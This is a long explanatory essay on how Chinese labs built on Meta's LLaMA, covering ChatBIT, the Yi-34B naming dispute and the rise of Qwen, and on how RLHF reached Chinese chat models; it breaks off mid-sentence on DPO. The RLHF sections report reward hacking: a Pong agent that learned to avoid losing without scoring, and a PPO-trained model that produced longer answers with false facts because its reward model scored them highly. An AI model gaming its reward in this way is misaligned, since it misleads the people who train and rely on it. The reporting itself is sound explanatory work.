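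They name the base as Llama 2 13B but say that Meta released it in February 2023, when only the first LLaMA existed. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also connects the model with Llama 2, but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens. Both details fit the original LLaMA-13B, so that was probably the base.

The claims about ChatBIT's quality were similarly muddled. Reuters reported that it had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure seems to come from LMSYS's evaluation of Vicuna-13B, which compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and Bard and used GPT-4 only as the judge. ChatBIT outscored Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Both models started from LLaMA-13B, so the comparison mostly shows that training on military dialogues helps a model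 answer military questions. Cheung considers ChatBIT a powerful model, but Reuters could not confirm its abilities or find out whether anyone had put it into service.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, who then helped to run Meta's AI research, doubted that the project had achieved much, because it used only 100,000 military dialogues while large models train on trillions of tokens. This comparison is poor because the trillions of tokens go into the base model, which Meta had already trained and the researchers got for free. For fine-tuning, 100,000 dialogues is a respectable number, nearly twice as many examples as Stanford used for Alpaca.

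Cheung describes another case besides ChatBIT, a simulation at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 helped choose radar-jamming strategies and raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Meta could do little about these uses because it can't control weights once people have downloaded them.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security, timing that Fortune (2024) found slightly awkward. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that some open model would become the world standard, and that it would be a Chinese one if the United States fell short.

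### What were the weights worth?

The Beijing startup Baichuan trained its models from scratch and compared them with LLaMA and its descendants. The scores below are percentages from *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023). MMLU is an English multiple-choice test on many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All five models have about 13 billion weights.

| Model | Starting point | C-Eval (Chinese) | MMLU (English) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
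|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | From scratch | 28.5 | 46.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | From scratch | 35.8 | 55.1 | 28.9 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | LLaMA-13B | 38.8 | 43.9 | 12.0 |
| Baichuan 1-13B | From scratch | 52.4 | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | From scratch | 58.1 | 59.2 | 52.8 |

Converting LLaMA to Chinese closed about a third of its C-Eval gap with Baichuan 2, 10.3 points out of 29.6, using roughly a hundredth of the computation. A Chinese character takes up three bytes, so the 120 gigabytes of training text held at most 40 billion characters, or some 23 billion tokens at the rate of Cui's sample sentence. Baichuan 2 trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many.

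However, the converted model scored lower than the original in English, and its mathematics score fell by over 40%. Baichuan's testing method may explain some of the drop. Cui and colleagues found that their chat models did worse when the prompt included solved examples, which is a common way to test base models. But training on a narrower set of texts can also make a model lose earlier abilities, and the slight fall in Open-Chinese-LLaMA's PIQA score is consistent with this.

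The table doesn't show how much LLaMA's weights would have helped a lab with Baichuan's resources. Testing that would require training LLaMA-13B further on Baichuan's 2.6 trillion tokens and comparing the result with Baichuan 2. As it is, the two models differ in their starting weights, the amount and quality of their data, and their vocabulary. One is also a chat model and the other a base model, and Baichuan reported its own model's scores. Baichuan 1 trained on about half as much text as Baichuan 2, not far from what LLaMA-13B had, and still scored 52.4 on C-Eval. So most of its lead in Chinese probably comes from the kind of text in its training data, and only a little from the amount.

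### Why the leading labs started from scratch

LLaMA was an awkward starting point for a company that wanted to sell a Chinese-language product. Yang and colleagues complain that two thirds of its training data came from a web collection that Meta had filtered to keep only English. By their measure, Llama 2's tokenizer, which also has 32,000 entries, needs about twice as many tokens as Baichuan 2's for the same text. A company running a popular chatbot would pay for those extra tokens with every answer. Converting LLaMA could fix its vocabulary but could not change the model's size or design.

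The licences were another problem. The first LLaMA's licence barred commercial use. Llama 2's allowed it, but Tencent would have needed Meta's permission because its WeChat app has over a billion users.

A well-funded startup could also afford to train a model from scratch, though this was far beyond most university groups. Baichuan used 1,024 of Nvidia's A800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market under the American export rules, and got more than 180 trillion operations a second out of each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so its 13-billion-parameter model needed about 2 × 10²³ operations, or less than two weeks' work at that speed. Training its own model also gives a company experience it needs to build the next, larger one.

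These labs still made heavy use of LLaMA's design, so their models are easily mistaken for models trained from its weights. In mid-2023, *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 models that could handle Chinese. Its table lists "LLaMA" as the architecture of both Chinese-Vicuna, which contains Meta's weights, and Baichuan-7B, which does not. The same ambiguity led to a public row over Yi-34B later that year.

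### From Llama to Qwen

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released two models trained from Meta's weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (from Llama 3.1) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (from Llama 3.3). They were among six smaller models published alongside its reasoning model R1, which was built on DeepSeek's own V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek made all six by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning models.

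The other four models started from Alibaba's Qwen. In DeepSeek's tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version solved 70.0%. By then, Chinese developers could use a good base model made in China.

Developers elsewhere were moving to Qwen as well. Alibaba offered some models small enough for a laptop and others meant for data centres, most under a licence with few conditions. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and even its smallest version had 109 billion weights, too many for the cheap experiments that had made LLaMA popular. According to a December 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63% of new derivative models on the site were based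 on Chinese ones.

By spring 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. These counts reflect popularity more than quality. Many of the uploads are compressed copies or one-off experiments that hardly anyone uses.

Meanwhile, Meta was becoming less open. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bloomberg reported in December that Meta was using Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train its next model. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private, though it hoped to open later versions.

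American researchers and companies now build on Chinese weights, as Chinese groups built on LLaMA. In January 2025 a Berkeley team made a reasoning model, Sky-T1, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for less than $450. Weeks later researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made another, s1, by fine-tuning the same Alibaba model on 1,000 examples. Berkeley and Stanford had earlier used Meta's weights to produce Vicuna and Alpaca.

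Commercial developers have been less open about the practice. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without saying which model it was built on. After a user found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model's identifier, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi's weights. Cursor said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model, and its own training for the rest.

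## Was Yi-34B built on LLaMA?

The Beijing startup 01.AI used LLaMA's architecture for its Yi-34B model but almost certainly trained the weights itself. Newspaper accounts in late 2023 and early 2024 did not clearly distinguish the architecture from the weights. The dispute began when a developer asked 01.AI to change two names in the model's files.

### Two names in the model's files

01.AI released Yi-34B in early November 2023, and it soon led Hugging Face's ranking of open base models. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, had founded the company months earlier. TechNode reported that the company was worth $1 billion after a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit.

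Within days the developer Eric Hartford posted on Yi's Hugging Face page. He praised the model but said it had exactly Llama's architecture, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors. He asked the company to use Llama's names instead.

A lab publishes a model's weights as a set of named arrays of numbers, called tensors. To load them, a program builds an empty network in which every slot has a name, such as "input_layernorm" in layer 12. It then looks for each name in the file and copies the numbers into the matching slot. If the file has the right numbers under another name, the program either stops with an error or leaves the slot filled with meaningless starting values.

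The two renamed tensors in each layer hold the scaling factors for RMSNorm, which the layer applies once before attention and once before the feed-forward block. They are named "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama software and were named "ln1" and "ln2" in Yi's files. Yi-34B has 60 layers, so the renaming affected 120 tensors of 7,168 numbers each, or about 860,000 of its 34 billion weights. Renaming the tensors doesn't change the weights, so the model gives the same answers.

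The names did matter for compatibility. By late 2023, developers had written many programs to compress, fine-tune and run Llama models, and each would have needed a small change to handle Yi. One user in the thread reported that ExLlamaV2, one such program, could run Yi after little more than a rename. Hartford expected others to republish the model with Llama's names if 01.AI didn't, and the user chargoddard soon did. *Yi-34B-Llama / config.json*, the settings file of that copy, gives the same dimensions as 01.AI's original.

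Developers had already done this with another Chinese model, Baichuan 2. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) lists two "LLaMAfied" copies of it from September 2023 and files both under "llama-2", although Baichuan trained the model from scratch.

The names also affected who got credit. Anyone who opens a file with Llama's names can see whose design it follows, and new names make this a little harder to notice.

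### 01.AI's reply and the licence

Richard Lin, the Yi team's open-source director, replied on 14 November that Hartford was right and that 01.AI would switch to Llama's names. He said the team had renamed several things in the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. Under the current settings file, *Yi-34B / config.json*, software loads the model as "LlamaForCausalLM", Hugging Face's name for a Llama-type language model.

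The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* described Yi as "built on" Meta's system. 01.AI told the newspaper that it had changed the names for testing and had not meant to hide the model's source. Hartford saw nothing odd in sharing an architecture and pointed out that the training data were completely different. But an anonymous entrepreneur in Hangzhou thought 01.AI should have followed the open-source custom of giving credit, as a researcher does when citing a paper.

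Nobody outside the company can check Lin's explanation. If 01.AI wanted to hide the architecture, it did so badly, because it kept the names of seven of the nine tensors in a Llama layer. However, it had also published its own file defining the network under the name Yi. According to TechNode, the company told Chinese media that it had based the design on the proven structure of GPT, a description that fits nearly every chatbot and leaves out Llama, the much closer model.

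Some users in Hartford's thread worried more about the licence. One, JosephusCheung, argued that the Llama 2 licence covers Meta's code as well as its weights, and forbids using either to improve a competing language model. On that reading, if 01.AI officially adopted Llama's format, it would have to declare Yi a derivative of Llama or break the licence. As a derivative, Yi would come under Meta's 700-million-user limit.

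A maintainer of Hugging Face's Transformers library answered that Meta's licence does not apply to the library's code. Hugging Face had made sure of this when it adapted Llama for the library, so people can load Yi in Llama's format without using any of Meta's licensed material. JosephusCheung later asked, in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, what the new label meant for ownership of models based on Yi. The reply was that 01.AI had explicitly used Llama's architecture, but this did not make Yi a derivative of Llama.

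### The New York Times article and EleutherAI's rebuttal

The story reached a much larger audience on 21 February 2024, when the New York Times published an article on how far China's AI industry depended on American technology. It reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the startup had then trained the system "with new data to make it more powerful". Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI started with Meta's weights and trained them further, as the makers of Chinese LLaMA had done.

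EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published a rebuttal arguing that the reporters had misread the Hugging Face thread, in which Hartford had asked only for compatible names. EleutherAI had faced the same kind of problem with several of its early releases.

EleutherAI's main argument was that Llama 2's architecture contained nothing secret for 01.AI to take. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had already published all the important changes it made to the 2017 Transformer. Meta had not released the details of its training data or its training software, which would have helped a competitor most, so 01.AI had to collect its own English and Chinese text and build its own training system. EleutherAI concluded that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on other language models, including Google's PaLM, whose weights Google never released.

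This conclusion goes too far. In March 2024, two weeks after the newspaper article, 01.AI acknowledged in its technical report, *Yi* (2024), that it had based its code on LLaMA's implementation. There is no similar link to PaLM. The report does not make clear whether 01.AI worked from Meta's files or Hugging Face's version, a difference that would matter for the licence.

01.AI also listed its changes to LLaMA's design, and they are small:

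- Both Yi models use grouped-query attention, which Llama 2 uses only in its 70-billion-parameter version.
- The feed-forward block is narrower than in the 2017 Transformer, at about 8/3 of the model's width instead of four times. This is hardly a change, because LLaMA had already done the same. Yi-34B's block is in fact slightly wider than the formula gives.
- The rotary position embeddings turn more slowly. In LLaMA, the slowest pair of numbers goes full circle after about 54,000 tokens. In Yi-34B, this takes about 25 million, which helps the model handle long documents. 01.AI got this idea from researchers at Meta too.

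Yi also has its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 2's.

### Could the weights have come from Meta?

01.AI says it trained both Yi models from scratch. The dimensions of the published models are one way to check this. The width below is the number of entries in each token's vector.

| Model | Width | Layers | Attention heads | Key-value heads | Feed-forward width | Vocabulary |
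|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Llama 2-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 11,008 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, Llama 2-13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 13,824 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA-33B | 6,656 | 60 | 52 | 52 | 17,920 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 64 | 22,016 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 8 | 28,672 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama-34B | 8,192 | 48 | 64 | 8 | 22,016 | 32,000 |
| **Yi-6B** | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 11,008 | 64,000 |
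| **Yi-34B** | 7,168 | 60 | 56 | 8 | 20,480 | 64,000 |

No Llama model that Meta had released by November 2023 has the same shape as Yi-34B. The closest is LLaMA-33B, which also has 60 layers, but its query matrix in each layer has 6,656 rows and columns, while Yi-34B's has 7,168. LLaMA-33B's weights therefore don't fit into Yi-34B, so 01.AI could not simply have loaded them and continued training.

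01.AI could still have reused LLaMA's weights despite the different dimensions. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) lists pruning, which removes parts of a large model to make a smaller one, and upcycling, which starts a larger model from the weights of a smaller one. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) identified which layers it used. Llama 2-70B is at least as large as Yi-34B in every dimension except vocabulary. Removing 20 layers, an eighth of the width, one attention head in eight and some of the feed-forward units would match Yi's other dimensions exactly. There is no evidence that 01.AI did this, but the dimensions alone can't rule it out.

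For Yi-6B, the dimensions are much weaker evidence. It has the same width, feed-forward width, and number of layers and attention heads as Meta's 7-billion-parameter models, so most of Meta's matrices would fit unchanged. Only the vocabulary tables and the keys and values differ. In May 2023, Google researchers published a way of converting the keys and values that takes little compute. It averages them over each group of heads, then trains the model a little more. A lab could have given LLaMA-7B the shape of Yi-6B in an afternoon, although the result would have needed further training to work well.

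Yi-34B's scores during training are better evidence. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the model that 01.AI had saved along the way. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, Yi-34B scored 27.9% after 47 billion tokens, 24.7% after 102 billion, 38.4% after 149 billion and 71.5% after almost 3 trillion. Meta's finished LLaMA-33B scores about 58%. A model that started with those weights would probably have kept some of that ability, and if pruning had damaged it, 100 billion tokens of training should have repaired much of the damage. Yi-34B instead scored near chance at first, like a model with no earlier training. Three of the paper's authors also worked on Yi, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the company.

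Researchers have also compared weights directly, but only for the smaller Yi-6B. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared it with Llama 2-7B using several measures of similarity. One of them, AWM, compares the attention weights of two models and gives a score of up to 1. Yi-6B and the French model Mistral-7B each scored 0.0067 against Llama 2-7B, while models fine-tuned from a common base scored at least 0.997. Two other measures put Yi-6B far below models with a common base. A fourth gave 0.89, but it often gives high scores to unrelated models.

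Chen and colleagues had classed the two models as independent before they started, so they were not trying to settle the dispute. This doesn't affect the scores, which depend only on the weights. A more serious problem is that their examples of related models had gone through only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which changes weights much less than 01.AI's 3.1 trillion tokens of training would. Zhu and colleagues could still detect Llama 2's weights in a model after 750 billion more tokens, but that is only about a quarter of 01.AI's total. The comparison also leaves out the first LLaMA. Still, all the available evidence suggests that 01.AI did not copy LLaMA's weights, and the only evidence ever offered that it did was the shared design.

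### How much was the design worth?

01.AI got at least three things from LLaMA's design: working code, compatible tools and a lower risk of failure. The company has thanked the Llama community for reducing the effort of building a model from scratch. By TechNode's dates, it was only five months old when it released Yi-34B. Training the model took about 6.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which would take 1,024 chips about 40 days at the speed Baichuan achieved. A startup on that schedule had little time to test its own designs, and a failed run would have been very expensive.

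01.AI may also have used Meta's training settings. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Too high a rate can make training unstable and too low a rate wastes computation, so labs run experiments to choose it. 01.AI's maximum rates were 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Yi-6B and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Yi-34B, the same as Meta had published for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-33B. Using Meta's rates could have let 01.AI skip some of those experiments, but these are common round numbers, so the match may be a coincidence.

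EleutherAI is right that no single part of the design was new. LLaMA added proof that the whole combination trained stably in a model with 65 billion weights, and code that anyone could run. PaLM had shown in 2022 that several of the same parts worked at an even larger size, so 01.AI could probably have built a similar model without Meta's example, but it would have taken longer. EleutherAI also acknowledges that Llama had become the standard for open-weight software, and that labs that didn't follow it were at a disadvantage.

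But the design can't explain why Yi-34B was good. LLaMA-33B has almost the same architecture, the same number of layers and nearly as many weights, yet it scores about 14 points lower on MMLU. The tests were not run in exactly the same way, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. 01.AI trained Yi-34B on more than twice as much text and filtered it heavily. In *Yi*, the company argues that a standard architecture is good enough if the data are good enough, and it credits the model's performance mainly to its work on data. 01.AI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the comparison with LLaMA-33B supports it.

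LLaMA probably saved 01.AI some months of engineering, but not the main cost of making the model. "Built on LLaMA" is a fair description of Yi's code and architecture, but it is misleading about the weights, the data and most of the computation.

### Qwen and Baichuan did the same

Other Chinese labs had already used LLaMA's design and been more open about it. In June 2023 Baichuan released its first model, Baichuan-7B, and stated in the documentation that it had the same design as LLaMA. Its width, number of layers, number of heads and feed-forward width matched those of LLaMA-7B. Baichuan trained its own weights on 1.2 trillion tokens and used a vocabulary of 64,000. It made a larger change in its next model, Baichuan-13B, replacing the rotary position embeddings with a method that lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

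Alibaba wrote in its first Qwen technical report, from September 2023, that it had adopted LLaMA's approach with some modifications. It listed five:

- Separate tables for reading and writing tokens.
- Rotary position embeddings, with the rotation frequencies stored at higher precision.
- No constant terms (biases) in most layers, but biases in the calculation of queries, keys and values, which helped with texts longer than those in training.
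- RMSNorm, applied before each block.
- SwiGLU, with a feed-forward width of 8/3 of the model's width.

LLaMA already had separate input and output token tables, rotary embeddings, RMSNorm before each block, and SwiGLU with the narrower feed-forward width, so the only changes on this list are the extra biases and the higher precision. Qwen-7B also has the same width and number of layers and heads as LLaMA-7B. Its vocabulary is far larger, at about 152,000 tokens, because Alibaba wanted it to handle Chinese and other languages efficiently.

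DeepSeek's first general language model, which it described in January 2024, also followed LLaMA closely, though DeepSeek made the large version deeper, with 95 layers. Companies outside China also did this. In September 2023 the French company Mistral, two of whose founders had helped create LLaMA at Meta, released a 7-billion-parameter model with much the same design. Yi attracted attention because of the changed names and its high ranking, but its architecture was no closer to LLaMA's than those of several other models that caused no scandal.

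### How far the flagship models have moved since

Chinese labs' largest models no longer look much like LLaMA. One clear difference is that they store much less data for each token as they generate text, which makes long conversations much cheaper to serve. LLaMA-33B stores a key and a value of 6,656 numbers each in all 60 layers, or about 799,000 numbers per token. Yi-34B shares keys and values between heads and stores about 123,000. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a much larger model, but it compresses keys and values into 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 35,000.

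The feed-forward blocks changed even more, as labs switched to mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. In April 2025, Alibaba made the same change in its largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token. The smaller Qwen3 models stayed much closer to LLaMA. Alibaba removed the biases it had added in 2023 and rescaled the queries and keys instead, but kept the rest of the design.

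By 2026 some labs had replaced most of the attention layers too, as Moonshot did in Kimi K3. In 2023 developers could run Yi-34B with software written for Llama after changing two names, but they need new code to run a model like K3.

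## How did reinforcement learning from human feedback reach Chinese chat models?

Baichuan, Alibaba and Zhipu all used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn their base models into chatbots, following a paper that OpenAI published in March 2022. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had begun developing RLHF because they worried that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. Companies copied it because people preferred the resulting chatbots.

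### Human choices as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well a program has done. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a program trained on a bad formula may earn a high reward while doing something its designers didn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this problem with fears that the objectives of AI systems would not match human values, and proposed learning the reward from people's choices. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was one of the six authors.

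In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices. If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Two statisticians published this formula in 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way. The robot or game-playing program then trained on the reward model's scores, so nobody had to watch thousands of hours of play. Simulated robots trained with 700 human choices did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 900 choices, the researchers got a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though they had no formula for scoring a backflip.

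Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, which had already learned rewards from comparisons. Their advance was to make it work with deep networks on much harder tasks. They also found that the reward model could go wrong if people compared clips only at the start of training. One program trained this way learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

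OpenAI then tried the method on text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the motive was again long-term safety. False statements in summaries are easy to spot and do little harm, but the researchers expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. OpenAI released almost 65,000 of the comparisons. Alibaba later used them to test the reward model for its Qwen chatbots, and the reward model predicted the human choice about 70% of the time.

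### InstructGPT's three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any request. The paper came mainly from OpenAI's Alignment team. Its models, called InstructGPT, were built on GPT-3, a base model that often ignored what users asked for.

OpenAI began with ordinary fine-tuning. It hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

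In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer puts out a single score instead of a probability for every token. For each pair of answers, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the contractor preferred, y_l the other answer, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula above is the 2017 formula in another form, because e^a/(e^a + e^b) equals σ(a − b).

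Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice. One answer explains how to do it, and the other says that rice is a popular grain. The contractor prefers the first, but the untrained reward model scores it 0.5 and the other 1.5. The difference of −1 gives the contractor's choice a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. A gap of 3 points in favor of the preferred answer would give a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The gradient on the score gap is proportional in size to one minus the probability, so training changes the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

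A ranking of nine answers to one prompt contains 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

The third step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model as the scorer. The quantity to maximise was the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

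R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model from step one gives to it. Suppose an answer scores 2 and training has made it 150 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with β = 0.2 the penalty is 1 and half the reward remains. Stiennon and colleagues had argued that such a penalty stops the model from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

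OpenAI added one more term to the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary training text. Without it, RLHF lowered scores on several standard language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax".

The maximising algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017 for games and simulated robots. It uses another network, the critic, to predict at each point in an answer how much reward will follow. If the answer does better than the critic predicted, PPO makes its tokens more likely, and if it does worse, less likely. PPO also limits each change, which matters because one large bad step can wreck a language model. With a limit of 10%, raising a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.22 can increase the objective, but raising it further in the same round adds nothing.

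Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the answer should have come only from the user's text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally, so a company with a decent base model could get a much better product with little extra computation.

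InstructGPT was not much safer in other respects. It usually obeyed harmful requests, and when asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. During training, OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first.

### Baichuan 2 follows the recipe

Chinese labs began to publish their own versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback in mid-2023, after ChatGPT had shown what the method could do. Baichuan's chat models, released in September 2023, followed InstructGPT especially closely. Yang and colleagues report that Baichuan first fine-tuned its base models on more than 100,000 examples, then trained a reward model with the same loss as InstructGPT. Baichuan sorted its prompts into more than 200 narrow categories so that the reward model's training data would cover every common kind of request.

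Baichuan tested the reward model on pairs of answers and grouped the results by how much better one answer was than the other:

| Gap between the two answers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The low figure in the first row is hardly a fault, because there was no clear winner. The last row is more worrying, because the model still got almost one in five clear cases wrong. OpenAI had similar trouble. Its contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy.

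All the answers in the training pairs came from Baichuan's own models. Adding answers from other developers' models and public datasets did not make the reward model more accurate. Baichuan could take OpenAI's formula from a paper, but it had to collect its own comparisons.

For the reinforcement learning, Baichuan ran PPO with four models at once. The actor wrote answers, the reward model scored them, the critic predicted the scores, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model served as the reference for the drift penalty. Baichuan first trained the critic alone for 20 steps, so that the actor would not learn from an untrained critic, and then ran 350 iterations. It lowered the penalty weight β from 0.2 at the start to 0.005. At the end, the answer that lost a full point to the penalty in the earlier example would lose only 0.025 points.

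Baichuan also used RLHF for safety. Ten experts and 50 outsourced workers produced 200,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The company trained its models with a reward that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. In its own tests, the answers became much less harmful and stayed about as helpful.

Alibaba described a very similar process for Qwen-Chat in the same month, and cited the 2017 paper and InstructGPT as the work it followed. It too ran PPO with four networks, and it trained the critic alone for 50 steps. Like OpenAI, it mixed in ordinary training text to reduce the alignment tax. It also adopted a step from Anthropic, training its reward model on a large, rough set of comparisons before using its own carefully labelled ones.

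Alibaba's reward model picked the better answer in 74.8% of pairs written by Qwen models before RLHF, but in only 69.7% when the pairs included answers from models that had been through it. The reward model may have become less reliable as the answers changed, which is the problem the drift penalty is meant to limit, or the later pairs may simply have been closer in quality. In a test with 300 Chinese instructions, human judges clearly preferred Qwen-14B with RLHF to the version with fine-tuning alone, though GPT-4 still did better.

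### What the recipe left out

OpenAI's paper gave the formulas and the amounts of data, but not the code or many of the tricks needed to keep PPO stable. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance complained in July 2023 that repeated failures made researchers reluctant to try RLHF.

In training with a plain version of PPO, the reward rose steadily and the loss looked healthy, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers as improving. The model had found patterns that earned high scores, and all its answers had grown longer. The reward model was easy to exploit in this way. For a prompt asking who the gymnast Zou Kai was, the reward model scored a short, correct answer much lower than a longer one that got his birthplace and year of birth wrong and said he competed at the Sydney Olympics, which took place when he was 12.

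The group tested the fixes one by one and combined the best into a version of PPO it named PPO-max. This version rescales the rewards and cuts off extreme ones, penalises drift from the starting model at every token, and trains the critic in advance. The drift penalty mattered most for long training runs. On prompts about harmful subjects, annotators preferred the answers of the English model trained with PPO-max 62% of the time and those of its fine-tuned predecessor 5% of the time. On ordinary requests the gap was smaller, at 44% to 30%. The group released its code and reward models, so other Chinese developers could start from a working implementation.

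Zheng and colleagues took some safety reasoning from US labs along with the method. They write that safety has to advance faster relative to capabilities, citing OpenAI's plans for advanced AI. They also adopted the goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, a phrase that OpenAI's paper had borrowed from Anthropic researchers.

Zhipu ran into other problems when it applied RLHF to ChatGLM, its public chatbot. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) reports that the model lost some of what it had learned in fine-tuning. It no longer gave its name as ChatGLM when users asked, and it sometimes produced broken JSON, a data format that other programs need to read. Zhipu's solution was a variation on OpenAI's extra term that used a few of the human-written examples from the fine-tuning stage instead of ordinary text.

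A second problem was that InstructGPT's loss function only compares answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 might be excellent for a mathematics problem and poor for a poem. Zhipu therefore generated a reference answer to each prompt in advance and rewarded the model for beating that answer's score. Zhipu also balanced the data so that the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one, to keep the reward model from favouring long answers.

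Zhipu trained the reward model on 221,866 human comparisons, but the model predicted people's choices only 65% of the time. Even so, Hou and colleagues report "15% more wins" for the 32-billion-parameter RLHF model than for its fine-tuned version, meaning a gap of 15 percentage points. On 400 Chinese instructions, the RLHF model won 30% of the comparisons, the fine-tuned model won 15%, and 55% were ties. The RLHF model won by 40% to 8% in creative writing, but by only 16% to 14% in mathematics. Human raters reward good style, and the reward model was bad at telling whether a proof or a piece of code was right.

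Some labs skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, including 01.AI, whose Yi chat model did well after supervised fine-tuning alone. Training with proximal policy optimization (PPO) took a lot of computing power. Hou and colleagues estimate that using it to train a model with 32 billion weights takes at least eight servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for two to three days.

### DPO removes the reward model

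In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper mainly from Stanford, showed how to get the same result without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from OpenAI's objective, the reward minus the drift penalty. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer the probability

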